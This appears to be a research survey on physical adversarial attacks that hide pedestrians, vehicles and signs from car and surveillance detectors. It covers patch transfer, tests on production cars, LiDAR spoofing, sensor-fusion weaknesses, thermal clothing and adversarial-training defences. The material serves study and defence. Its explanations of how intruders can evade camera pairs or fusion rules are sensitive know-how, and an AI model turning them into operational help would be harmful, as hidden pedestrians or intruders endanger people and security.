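The target's score falls as much as its sensitivity allows when the gradients point the same way ($\cos\theta = 1$), and does not fall when they are at right angles. Suppose both models are equally sensitive, give a pedestrian a score of 0.9, and have a detection threshold of 0.3. A pattern that lowers the score from the attacker's model by 0.7, to 0.2, hides her from that model. If $\cos\theta = 0.5$, the target's score drops by only 0.35, to 0.55, so the target still detects her. Real patches change the image too much for this formula to be accurate, but they too can transfer partly and still leave the score above the threshold.

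Yan, Hu and colleagues, in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (April 2026), argue that transfer also fails because most earlier patterns attack only one stage of the detector. If a pattern lowers the scores but the model still places its boxes accurately, the later stages can recover a valid detection. Their patch, TriPatch, is designed to lower the scores, push the boxes off the pedestrian, and make the overlap filter delete more boxes. They tested it digitally and physically, and report a higher attack success rate than earlier methods across several detectors.

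Some of those aims don't hide the target. A car may still brake for a pedestrian whose detection box has shifted to one side. The overlap filter keeps the highest-scoring box in each group of overlapping boxes, so on its own it can't hide a person standing alone.

Yan and colleagues describe their attacker as black-box, seeing only the detector's final output. But their method uses gradients to adjust the patch, and a closed product does not provide them. To attack such a product, the attacker would have to prepare the patch on another model and rely on it also working against the product.

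### Thirty tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested transfer on commercial cars and presented the study at a security conference in February 2025. They tested traffic-sign recognition, in which a camera behind the windscreen reads signs and the car displays them to the driver. The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 or 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States, and labelled them C1 to C4 to keep them anonymous. C1 recognised stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, and C2 recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign.

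The team selected three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: RP2 from 2018, SIB from Zhao and colleagues' *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE from 2022. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. Two of the rebuilt attacks came within about three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB did better than the original. The team prepared each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested the six resulting patterns on five pairs of car and sign, running each of the 30 combinations three times.

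The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed-limit sign on passing it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two, both against C2's stop-sign recognition, worked in all three runs. Overall, 6 of 90 runs succeeded, or 6.67 percent, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6 percent in the original papers. One successful pattern came from RP2 and the other from SIB, and for both attacks the version prepared on the other public detector failed. C2 still recognised speed-limit signs under every attack. FTE had fooled a production car in its original paper but fooled none of these four. The team reported the stop-sign weakness to C2's manufacturer.

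The same study tested printed stop-sign patterns outdoors against six research detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOS, DETR, Mask R-CNN and two versions of Faster R-CNN.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Frames missed by the six research detectors | Combinations that fooled a production car |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 0 of 10 |

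FTE had by far the best transfer rate in its original paper but did worst in both of the new tests. An attack's transfer rate on one set of detectors is evidently a poor predictor of its rate on another.

The headline comparison of 6.67 percent with 51.6 percent uses two different measures. The original papers generally counted frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the car tests counted whole runs in which the sign never appeared on the driver's display. The different measures account for part of the gap, and the cars account for the rest.

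Three runs are also too few to show that an attack always works or never works. An attack with a true success rate of 40 percent would succeed in all three runs about 6 percent of the time, and one with a true success rate of 60 percent would be equally likely to fail in all three. The team notes that earlier studies had tried each attack on a car only once.

The 6.67 percent average applies to an attacker who picks a pattern without testing it first. An attacker who rented C2 and tried all six patterns on its stop-sign recognition would have found two that worked, but none would have worked on the other three cars. A manufacturer therefore learns little from the average and needs the result for its own car.

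Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them. The harm was also limited because a driver who misses the symbol on the display can still see the sign.

### Why hiding has to succeed every time

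While investigating why there were so many failures, the researchers found that three of the four cars store a sign's position in memory. They showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, while C1 did not store it at all. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds. The study calls the longer storage "spatial memorization", in which the car keeps the sign's type and position until it has passed the place, however long that takes.

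This memory makes hiding harder, because one good look at the sign is enough for the car. Let $d$ be the distance at which the car can first recognise the sign, $v$ its speed, and $t$ the time it needs to memorise the sign. On the way to the sign it has roughly

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

opportunities to do so. Let $f_j$ be the chance that an attack works during opportunity $j$. If the opportunities are independent, a hiding attack must work in all of them, while an appearing attack needs to work only once to plant a false sign in the car's memory:

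$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j).$$

Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of a car's approach to a sign and always works in the second half, for an average success rate of 50 percent. It would never succeed at hiding a real sign, because the car would have already stored the sign in the first half, but it would always succeed at making a fake sign appear.

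The table gives both chances for attacks that work equally well at every opportunity.

| Success at each opportunity | Hiding, 2 opportunities | Appearing, 2 opportunities | Hiding, 5 opportunities | Appearing, 5 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 64% | 96% | 33% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 90% | almost 100% | 77% | almost 100% |

For equal values of $f_j$, hiding is never easier than an attack that needs to work only once, because an attack that works every time has also worked at least once. This holds even if the opportunities are not independent, although the exact percentages depend on whether they are.

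Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of this formula to their outdoor measurements. In white-box tests, RP2's success rate fell from 57 percent when counted by frame to 7 percent over the whole approach, FTE's from 48 to 5 percent, and SIB's from 87 to 45 percent. In the transfer tests on the six research detectors, the average fell from 39 to 13 percent. SIB also has an appearing version, which had a lower success rate than the hiding version by frame but a higher one over the whole approach, at 88 percent against 45 in the white-box test and 64 percent against 12 in transfer.

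The memory does not explain the differences between the cars. No attack fooled C1, which has no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled, C2, has one. The patterns probably failed on C1, at least, because they did not transfer to its detector. The team calls the memory only one potential major factor.

The formula's assumption that detections at different moments are independent is also doubtful. All 30 combinations gave the same result in each of their three runs, which looks more like a stable match or mismatch between pattern and detector than a series of independent chances. If a pattern that fools the car at one moment is likely to fool it at the next, hiding is easier than the formula implies.

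The 6.67 percent could understate how often the same patterns would succeed on a road, because the low test speed may have given the cars more opportunities to memorise each sign. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, and at 35 mph about 2 seconds. If it needs one second to memorise a sign, it gets about 13 opportunities at the lower speed and 2 at the higher. An attack that works 90 percent of the time at each opportunity would then hide the sign on about 25 percent of slow approaches and 81 percent of fast ones.

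The formula also counts an attack as failed even if the car recognises the sign late. This is reasonable for a car that only displays the sign, but a self-driving car needs time to brake. In the white-box test, RP2 hid the sign in 65 percent of frames at 15 to 20 metres and only 10 percent at 5 to 10 metres. A car that first recognised the sign 7 metres away could display it in time, but at 30 mph it would need about 15 metres to stop.

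### From signs to pedestrians and vehicles

Storing a sign's position is useful because the sign stays where it is. A pedestrian moves, so a car that relied on a minute-old sighting would brake for an empty spot and might miss her a few steps away. For people and moving traffic, cars need short-term tracking, which discards old positions much sooner. A parked vehicle falls in between, since its stored position is correct until somebody drives it away. The sign tests did not examine how production cars handle people or other vehicles.

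The argument about opportunities applies more directly to an alarm that sounds at the first detection. The intruder then has to stay hidden for the whole crossing, just as a sign has to stay hidden for the whole approach.

Success rates for one kind of object do not apply to another. In C2, some attacks hid the stop sign every time, but no equivalent attack hid the speed-limit sign, even though the camera and the car were the same. A person differs from a stop sign much more than a speed-limit sign does. A sign gives the attacker a flat, rigid surface that faces the road, whereas a jacket folds and turns with its wearer. But stop signs also look alike, which may make them easier for a detector to recognise than people, whose postures and clothes vary. A patterned jacket could therefore do better or worse than 6.67 percent against the same cars.

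### Swearingen's clothing and car wrap

The best-known recent tests on people and vehicles come from Bill Swearingen, a security researcher who designs patterns for clothes and cars through his project noRecognition. He unveiled the project at the Def Con hacker conference on 7 August 2026, after running 31.7 million digital tests, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He told the magazine that he had evaded detection by every model he had tested, but that a pattern that works against one model often fails against others. He is still looking for one that works against many.

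The clothing is advertised as having patterns that can scramble 11 models. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog summary of Swearingen's research, lists them as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. Only the five person detectors are relevant to hiding a person's body.

Only one of the 11 detectors came from deployed products, a person detector extracted from the software of commercial surveillance cameras. In simulation, clothing that covered the whole body hid the wearer from this detector in 148 of 240 evaluations (62 percent), compared with 90 percent for one publicly available detector.

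These tests had two good controls, according to hamradio.my. The people in them had not appeared in the pictures used to prepare the patterns, and Swearingen compared each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size to separate the effect of the design from that of covering the body. The 62 percent appears to be the rate before subtracting the plain garment's effect, so the design itself may contribute less.

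With an extracted copy, Swearingen could test against the real detector instead of a stand-in. For that version of the software, the pattern doesn't have to transfer from one detector to another, but printing, folds and distance can still weaken it, according to the blog.

There is less evidence from physical tests. Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera, which still recorded pictures. TechSpot quoted Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective," and reported that Donut Media would release a video later. The quoted statement doesn't include the number of passes, a comparison with the same car unwrapped, or what the system missed. The system could have failed to detect the car, read its plate or identify its model, and only the first failure would hide the car.

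Press accounts differ on how well Swearingen's patterns work. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, writes that Swearingen has demonstrated patterns that prevent surveillance cameras from detecting vehicles. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, writes that they can hinder some surveillance algorithms. Tsui's more cautious claim fits the published evidence better.

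Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. This may help wearers, but it also stops other researchers from checking the results. He also has a financial interest in the patterns. His crowdfunding campaign for the clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. In Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier worries that adversarial clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. He was writing about face recognition, but it is just as reasonable to demand such testing for clothing meant to hide the whole person.

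### What independent tests leave out

The tests on production cars covered two kinds of sign, but not pedestrians or other vehicles, for which a missed detection could do more harm. Feldman and colleagues' tests with emergency lights did involve a vehicle, but they did not use the driver-assistance products' own detectors.

Face recognition has had more outside scrutiny. Biometric Update reported in 2023 that IPVM, a surveillance industry research group, had compared face recognition in products from eight companies. IPVM found large differences between the products and accuracy that often fell short of the advertised 99 percent or better. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, tested disguises against live face recognition and concluded that digital attacks, although effective, do not capture the complexity of a live system. A comparable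 test of hiding from detection would send people in patterned and ordinary clothes past several commercial security cameras and count the alarms. Neither the academic studies of clothing nor Swearingen's published results include such a test.

Clothing studies at that time also rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or the way the clothes were worn, according to a passage quoted by VentureBeat (2020). *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) criticised researchers for public claims that went beyond their physical tests, and warned that people who rely on such clothing could be in danger if it fails. It recommended including people of different body shapes and people who use mobility aids in tests. A wheelchair, for example, changes the outline of the body and how much of a shirt the camera can see.

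Tests of production cars also need to cover darkness, rain and normal road speeds, and testers need to repeat them when the software changes. An update could remove the weakness in C2, or give C1 a weakness it did not have when tested in the car park.

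## Whether additional sensors protect against hiding

Printing a pattern on a jacket changes its colours but not its shape, so it should have little effect on LiDAR or radar. This is the main reason to expect protection from sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one account of the scene. The argument has three premises:

1. An attack that hides an object from one sensor leaves another sensor able to detect it.
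2. The fusion rule gives enough weight to the sensor that still detects the object.
3. The vehicle or alarm acts on the fused result.

Fusion stops an attack only if all three premises hold, so small weaknesses in each add up. If each premise held in 90 percent of the attacks for which the earlier ones held, fusion would stop only about 73 percent of attacks ($0.9^3$). In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that an attacker who disturbs a sensor does no harm unless the error survives fusion and the software that follows it.

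### Shapes that evade a camera and LiDAR together

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) chose shape as a single physical change that would affect both sensors. An object's shape determines where laser pulses strike it, as well as its outline and shading in a photograph. The team used a computer to reshape ordinary objects slightly until neither a camera detector nor a LiDAR detector found them.

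The detectors came from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two driving systems with public code. In the digital tests, an attack counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered the object.

| Test | Sensors | Altered object | Ordinary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects inserted digitally into 100 driving scenes | Camera and LiDAR | Missed in 91 to 100% of scenes | Always detected, because the team chose such scenes |
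| Printed 75 cm cube on a real road | LiDAR only | Missed in 107 of 108 frames | Missed in 15 of 99 frames |
| Printed cone on a miniature road | Camera and LiDAR | Missed at 18 of 20 positions | Missed at 1 of 20 positions |
| Simulated drive towards a cone at 30 km/h | Camera and LiDAR | 100 crashes in 100 runs | No crashes in 100 runs |

Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8 percent of the digital scenes, so the effect came from the computed shape, not just from damage. In the simulated drives, both detectors missed the cone in every frame, so the tracker received no detections of it.

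These results assume a white-box attacker who could also record the road in advance. The team printed only the cube at full size, and tested it with LiDAR alone against a detector from an Apollo version that was already old by publication. The miniature test included both sensors, but its positions correspond to a cone 3 to 3.5 metres in front of the car. By the team's figure, a car at 25 mph needs 7 metres to brake, so a detection at that range would come too late. The digital tests fill part of this gap, because the attack with the cone succeeded more than 95 percent of the time at distances from 5 to 35 metres.

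None of the tests included radar. Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest that adding it could make the attack harder, but warn that a change of shape can also alter radar reflections.

The study provides little evidence about hiding people and vehicles. The team tested a cone, a bench, a cube and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in, and avoided full-size cars because they are much harder to print. The attacker also made each object from scratch, whereas someone who wants to hide a pedestrian or an existing car has far less control over the shape.

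The Apollo and Autoware detectors are now several years old, but newer LiDAR detectors are not necessarily safer. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found recent LiDAR-only models as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as their predecessors. They argue that the field's benchmarks measure accuracy but not resistance to attack. Their result doesn't show that the 2021 cone would still work against the newer models.

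### Removing an object from LiDAR data

An attacker can also interfere with the LiDAR itself. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) aimed laser pulses at the sensor to make it, or the software that processes its data, discard genuine measurements from a chosen direction. A pedestrian in that direction remains visible to the camera and to people, but is missing from the LiDAR data that the detector receives.

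The attacker has to know the type of LiDAR and something about the driving software, but does not need the detector. That makes the attack easier than the shaped cone in that respect, but it is harder in another because somebody has to keep a laser on a moving sensor. With a car moving at 5 km/h, about walking pace, the team had a 92.7 percent success rate in removing 90 percent of the target's points. They also simulated collisions with a pedestrian at a crossing and with a stopped vehicle, but assumed ideal conditions for the laser.

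In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built equipment that tracks a car and aims automatically, and demonstrated attacks on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. Earlier attacks had been limited to walking pace. Their method for removing objects from the LiDAR's view can also work against recent sensors that give their pulses a "fingerprint" to distinguish them from fake ones. An earlier study by Sato's team of nine commercial LiDARs found weaknesses in both first-generation and later products, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. Neither road speed nor a newer sensor is therefore a complete defence, although the attacker still needs specialist equipment and a clear view of the car.

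Mirrors need no such equipment. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes them as a passive way to remove objects from LiDAR data or add false ones. Fusion software has difficulty dismissing the resulting conflict between LiDAR and camera because it looks like an ordinary mismatch between sensors. However, a mirror in front of the object also blocks the camera's view, so the object is behind cover rather than in plain view.

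A laser that removes a pedestrian from LiDAR data does not remove her from the camera image. An attacker would have to combine the laser with something like a patterned jacket to hide her from both. Cao, Wang and colleagues considered using a separate method for each sensor and rejected it because it costs more, is easier to notice and requires precise timing. It is therefore reasonably safe to assume that one sensor will still detect a pedestrian on the road. Whether that detection protects her depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree.

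### How a fusion rule can lose the object

Engineers can combine data from different sensors at different stages. In early fusion, the software merges raw or lightly processed data before it looks for objects. In mid-level fusion, separate networks turn each sensor's data into features, which are numerical summaries of what might be there, and another network combines these features. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines the detectors' results. Researchers define these terms differently, and some call mid-level fusion "early".

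Late fusion can use a neural network or fixed rules. The Apollo and Autoware versions in the 2021 cone study both use fixed rules. Cao, Wang and colleagues explain that such rules are easier to inspect and that engineers can add explicit safety measures to them.

To see how much the rule matters, suppose a patterned jacket makes the camera's detector miss a pedestrian in 90 percent of frames, while the LiDAR detector misses her in 5 percent. Each detector also reports a nonexistent object in 1 percent of frames, and the two detectors' errors are independent.

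| Rule | Frames in which the system misses the pedestrian | Frames with a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an object if either detector reports it | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Accept an object only if both report it | 90.5% | 0.01% |

The sensors and the attack are the same in both rows. Accepting an object that either sensor reports makes hiding difficult but doubles the number of false objects. Requiring both sensors to report it almost eliminates false objects but makes the pedestrian slightly easier to hide than with the camera alone. Real systems use more elaborate rules, but these involve the same trade-off.

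Some camera-LiDAR models learn how to combine data from the two sensors instead of following a hand-written rule. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six such models through the camera alone. The camera is normally the less important of the two sensors for locating objects in three dimensions, and LiDAR-only models outperform camera-only ones. If an untouched sensor could compensate for an attacked one, the LiDAR data should have kept the target's score high.

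LiDAR data gave some protection against hiding, but not enough to keep a vehicle's average score above a typical detection threshold of 0.3. A pattern on the back of the vehicle cut its average score across the six models that combine cameras and LiDAR from 0.728 to 0.156, a fall of 79 percent, while detection of other objects barely changed. In a model with cameras only, the same kind of attack cut the score from 0.955 to 0.095, a fall of 90 percent.

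Two of the six models also missed objects that had no pattern on them. When the team placed a pattern on the road in front of a stationary car, the two models' average precision for pedestrians fell from about 0.99 to 0.24 and 0.34, while the other four models were almost unaffected. Both vulnerable models process images with a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of a picture to one another. When the team retrained one of them with a network that works on small neighbourhoods of pixels, its sensitive areas became more concentrated on the objects. That change would help more against a pattern on the ground than against one on the vehicle.

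These figures may not hold for cars on the road. Cheng and colleagues had full knowledge of each model. They prepared the vehicle pattern on the first half of one recording and tested it on the second half, which showed the same vehicle and road. In their physical test, they photographed three people and a printed ground pattern with a phone, then paired the photographs with LiDAR data from an existing recording of a similar scene, so the LiDAR had not scanned those people. The pedestrians' average score in this test fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

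In simulation, the ground pattern worked well 7 to 9 metres from the car but had almost no effect at 10 metres. A car approaching at 25 mph would normally detect the pedestrians before it got that close, so the pattern is most dangerous to people who walk in front of a car that has stopped and is about to pull away. The study did not test the attack on rule-based late fusion, the type used in Apollo and Autoware, or on a complete vehicle.

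Attacking only the LiDAR can also hide objects from camera-LiDAR fusion models. When Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues removed LiDAR points but left the camera image unchanged, the detection rates of three such models dropped by 43 to 76 percent, because adding a second sensor had made the models depend on both.

### Why radar may not overrule the camera

Radar is a plausible backup for cameras because it is cheaper than LiDAR and works in darkness and fog. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much five fusion models rely on radar. Two of the models detect objects, and the other three estimate distances. The team altered the data from one sensor at a time.

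Strong blurring of the front camera's images cut the accuracy of the two object-detection models by about 25 percent, while deleting 70 percent of the radar points cut it by only about 3 percent. Because the models depended so little on radar, it could do little to replace a failed camera.

The loss levelled off at roughly 25 percent under nearly every kind of strong distortion. The recordings come from a car with several cameras, and the team distorted only the front camera's images. A plausible explanation is that the models lost most of what lay in front of the car and kept what the other cameras recorded. If so, the 25 percent figure understates the problem for a pedestrian in the car's path.

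Zhou, Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how engineers design these models. A camera image gives dense detail, while radar returns only scattered points, many of them unreliable. Models therefore often use the image to propose objects first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. Suppose a car approaches a woman whose patterned jacket hides her from the image-based step. The radar records a reflection from her body, but the software discards it as clutter because no object was proposed there. Filtering out false radar points this way also removes evidence that could have revealed the attack.

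The study used blurring and lens distortion across the image, not patterns that hide one object, so its figures aren't success rates for hiding attacks. They are evidence about how much weight fusion models give to radar, and they count against assuming that an extra sensor will correct the camera.

### An independent braking channel

A designer can avoid this problem by letting radar or LiDAR trigger emergency braking without confirmation from the camera, so that an attack on the camera can't block it. The drawback is false braking, which can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision.

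Let $q$ be the share of warnings from the independent channel that are genuine, $M$ the average harm that braking prevents when a warning is genuine, and $F$ the average harm of braking for nothing. Braking on every warning is worthwhile if

$$q > \frac{F}{M+F}.$$

If a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, about one warning in 1,000 must be genuine for an additional sensor channel to do as much good as harm. Suppose the channel gives one false warning every 1,000 kilometres, and the main system misses a real obstacle once every million kilometres. About one warning in 1,000 is then genuine, so the benefit only just matches the harm. If engineers make false warnings ten times rarer, the channel is clearly worthwhile.

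Attacks alone would hardly ever justify an independent braking channel. If a hiding attack happened once every billion kilometres, only about one warning in a million would be due to an attack. Ordinary failures, such as those caused by darkness and glare, are the reason to add one, and protection against attackers is a by-product.

Radar is particularly weak at detecting stationary vehicles because a parked car approaches at the same speed as a bridge, a road sign or a metal plate in the road. Many driver-assistance systems have therefore discounted stationary reflections to avoid braking for harmless objects. A pedestrian crossing straight ahead at right angles is similarly hard to detect because her sideways movement barely changes her distance from the car, although her swinging arms and legs produce some variation. Parked cars and crossing pedestrians are both likely targets of a hiding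 attack.

Emergency braking can also fail after a correct warning. Cao, Wang and colleagues cited a test in which the systems in popular cars of the time failed to prevent 60 percent of crashes, and they pointed out that a car that stops may still be hit from behind. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software suppressed braking.

In a less serious case in May 2024, an empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix. Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles and said the software had assigned the pole too low a damage score. The car had cameras, LiDAR and radar, but extra sensors could not correct an error about how much a collision would matter.

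### Camera-only cars and multi-sensor robotaxis

Developers of automated cars disagree about whether the extra sensors are worth having. Cheng and colleagues described Tesla as relying entirely on vision, while most developers, including Waymo and Baidu, combined cameras with LiDAR. Tesla stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in 2021, and kept its camera-based approach for the robotaxi service it launched in Austin in June 2025. Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars.

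Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has long argued that humans drive with their eyes, so cameras and good software should be enough. In August 2025, he added that LiDAR and radar make cars less safe, because the software has to choose which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict. Waymo argues instead that different sensors have different weaknesses and can compensate for one another.

The problem Musk raises is real, as the trade-off between missed pedestrians and false objects shows, but removing the other sensors means relying on the cameras even when they are wrong. If an attack hides a pedestrian from every camera, a car with only cameras has no other evidence that she is there. A second type of sensor can help against hiding attacks, but only if the software uses it well.

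US regulators have investigated ordinary failures in both camera-only and multi-sensor cars. In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after 354 complaints that Teslas from around the time the company dropped radar had braked for no apparent reason. Removing radar evidently did not end false braking. In October 2024, the agency began investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency also investigated Waymo in 2024 after the company's cars hit gates, chains and other objects that a competent driver would avoid.

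None of these cases is known to involve an attacker. The crashes in glare and dust are still relevant because they occurred in conditions where cameras work poorly but radar usually keeps working, though radar might not have prevented them. Comparing the two companies' crash rates wouldn't isolate the effect of the sensors, since their cars also differ in software, maps, operating areas and human supervision.

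### The painted wall

The best-known public test of this dispute is a March 2025 video by Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer and popular YouTuber. He blocked a road with a foam wall covered with a picture of the road beyond. A Tesla Model Y drove through the wall, while a test car with LiDAR stopped in front of it.

Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, instead of the newer "Full Self-Driving" software. The footage also appeared to show Autopilot switching off just before the impact, which started an argument about whether the system or the driver was in control. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, then repeated the test with "Full Self-Driving". A Model Y with an older onboard computer again failed to stop, but a Cybertruck with a newer one stopped. If that result is reliable, a camera-only system can detect such a wall, depending on its hardware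 and software.

The wall with a picture of a road on it is a poor example of a hiding attack. A person looking at a still image from the car's camera might also mistake the picture for a real road, at least from a distance, so the test doesn't distinguish a detector error from an illusion that also fools people. The hidden object was also a wall rather than a person or vehicle, and a handful of runs is too few to establish a failure rate.

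Rober's comparison illustrates the first premise well. A picture of a road on a wall can't change how long a laser pulse takes to reach the wall and return, so LiDAR still measures a flat surface a few metres ahead. But a reshaped object or a laser aimed at the sensor could defeat LiDAR, and the comparison included neither.

### Visible and thermal cameras in surveillance

Surveillance systems often pair an ordinary camera with a thermal one, especially at night. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that a pattern's success against an ordinary camera is then weak evidence that it would defeat the whole system. To hide from both cameras, clothing has to control its appearance in both colour and heat, which follow different physics.

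*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shirt designed to hide its wearer from detection by both ordinary and thermal cameras. It looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer switches on a built-in heating system. The heat reveals a coloured pattern to the ordinary camera and creates a second pattern in the thermal image. Activation takes up to 50 seconds, so the wearer has to plan ahead. A guard would see nothing unusual before then, whereas the main drawback of the loud garments on sale is that they attract attention.

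The team reports a success rate above 80 percent in physical tests in places such as streets and shopping malls. In digital tests against YOLOv5, however, the pattern succeeded only 49.9 percent of the time on one set of colour photographs, compared with 88.6 percent on one set of thermal images.

An intruder facing a camera pair that raises an alarm on either detection has to evade both at the same moment. If $a$ and $b$ are the success rates against the two cameras, the chance of evading both lies between

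$$\max(0,\, a+b-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(a,b).$$

For these rates, that is between 38.5 and 49.9 percent. The two rates come from different sets of images, so the range is only a rough guide, but even its upper end is far below the 88.6 percent for the thermal camera alone. The shirts may have done better in the physical tests partly because the team made them only from the ten patterns that had worked best digitally.

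Whether an attack hides someone also depends on the detection threshold. Long and colleagues count a person as hidden if the detector's confidence falls below 0.5. In one example, confidence fell from about 0.85 to under 0.4 on both cameras, but a system with a threshold of 0.3 might still have detected the wearer.

Other clothing targets only the thermal camera. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted insulating patches inside a garment that looks ordinary in visible light. Against YOLOv9, a detector from 2024, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time indoors and 77 percent outdoors. Randomly placed patches succeeded 27 and 23 percent of the time, so most of the effect came from the layout. The garment needs much less material and is easier to produce than the team's previous design, which took seven people 15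 days to make.

In daylight, a garment that hides a person only from the thermal camera shouldn't defeat a camera pair, because the ordinary camera still records a person in ordinary clothes. In an unlit yard at night, the ordinary camera may record almost nothing, so the intruder has to defeat only the thermal camera. On a hot day, the background can be nearly as warm as a person's skin and clothes, which leaves the thermal camera with little contrast, and a pattern designed to defeat the ordinary camera may be enough. An intruder can choose an hour and weather in which one camera works poorly, and then needs to defeat only the other.

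At night, the site owner can use floodlights to restore the ordinary camera's view, so that an intruder in thermal clothing must again evade both cameras. The alarm rule also matters. If the owner cuts false alarms from animals and warm machinery by requiring both cameras to agree, an intruder needs to evade only one of them. Adding a thermal camera under that rule makes him easier to miss, although a system that also records each disagreement between the cameras would still have a record of him.

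## Hardened detectors and monitors that notice a missing object

Besides adding sensors, engineers can harden the detector so that it keeps finding a person in a patterned jacket. They can also add a runtime monitor, a separate check for signs that perception has failed during operation. If hardening fails, the monitor is meant to reveal the missed detection soon enough for the car or alarm to react.

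Hardening a detector can reduce its accuracy or speed on ordinary images, which make up nearly everything a camera records. A monitor produces false alarms, and because attacks are rare, these can easily outnumber correct alarms.

### Training a detector on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with the correct labels, to the examples from which a detector learns. Engineers look for network parameters $\theta$ that solve

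$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector, $x$ an image, $y$ the correct boxes, and $L$ a measure of how wrong the detector's boxes are. The inner step searches a set of permitted changes, $\Delta$, for the change $\delta$ that increases $L$ the most. The outer step adjusts the detector to reduce $L$ on the changed image. The trained detector runs as fast as an ordinary one, but the training does not guarantee that it withstands changes outside $\Delta$.

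Wu and colleagues found that the protection can be narrow. After they trained a detector on stop signs carrying patches, patches on stop signs succeeded in 9 to 19 percent of images, compared with 38 to 85 percent for an undefended detector. Patches on people still succeeded in 65 to 68 percent of images, about the same as with no defence.

*PBCAT*, a 2025 computer-vision conference paper by Li, Zhu and colleagues, uses a broader $\Delta$. Its training images contain small, strong patches on the objects and a faint disturbance across the whole picture. The researchers added the disturbance because clothing can cover most of a body, and simply enlarging the training patches made the detector less robust. They suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

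The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses people or draws false boxes. The attacker knew each defence. The card follows the method of Thys and colleagues, and the textured clothing follows that of Hu and colleagues. The last column covers clothing that resembles ordinary camouflage.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Patterned card | Textured clothing | Camouflage clothing |
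|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Best score among ten other defences | 96.8 | 64.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Best earlier adversarial training | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

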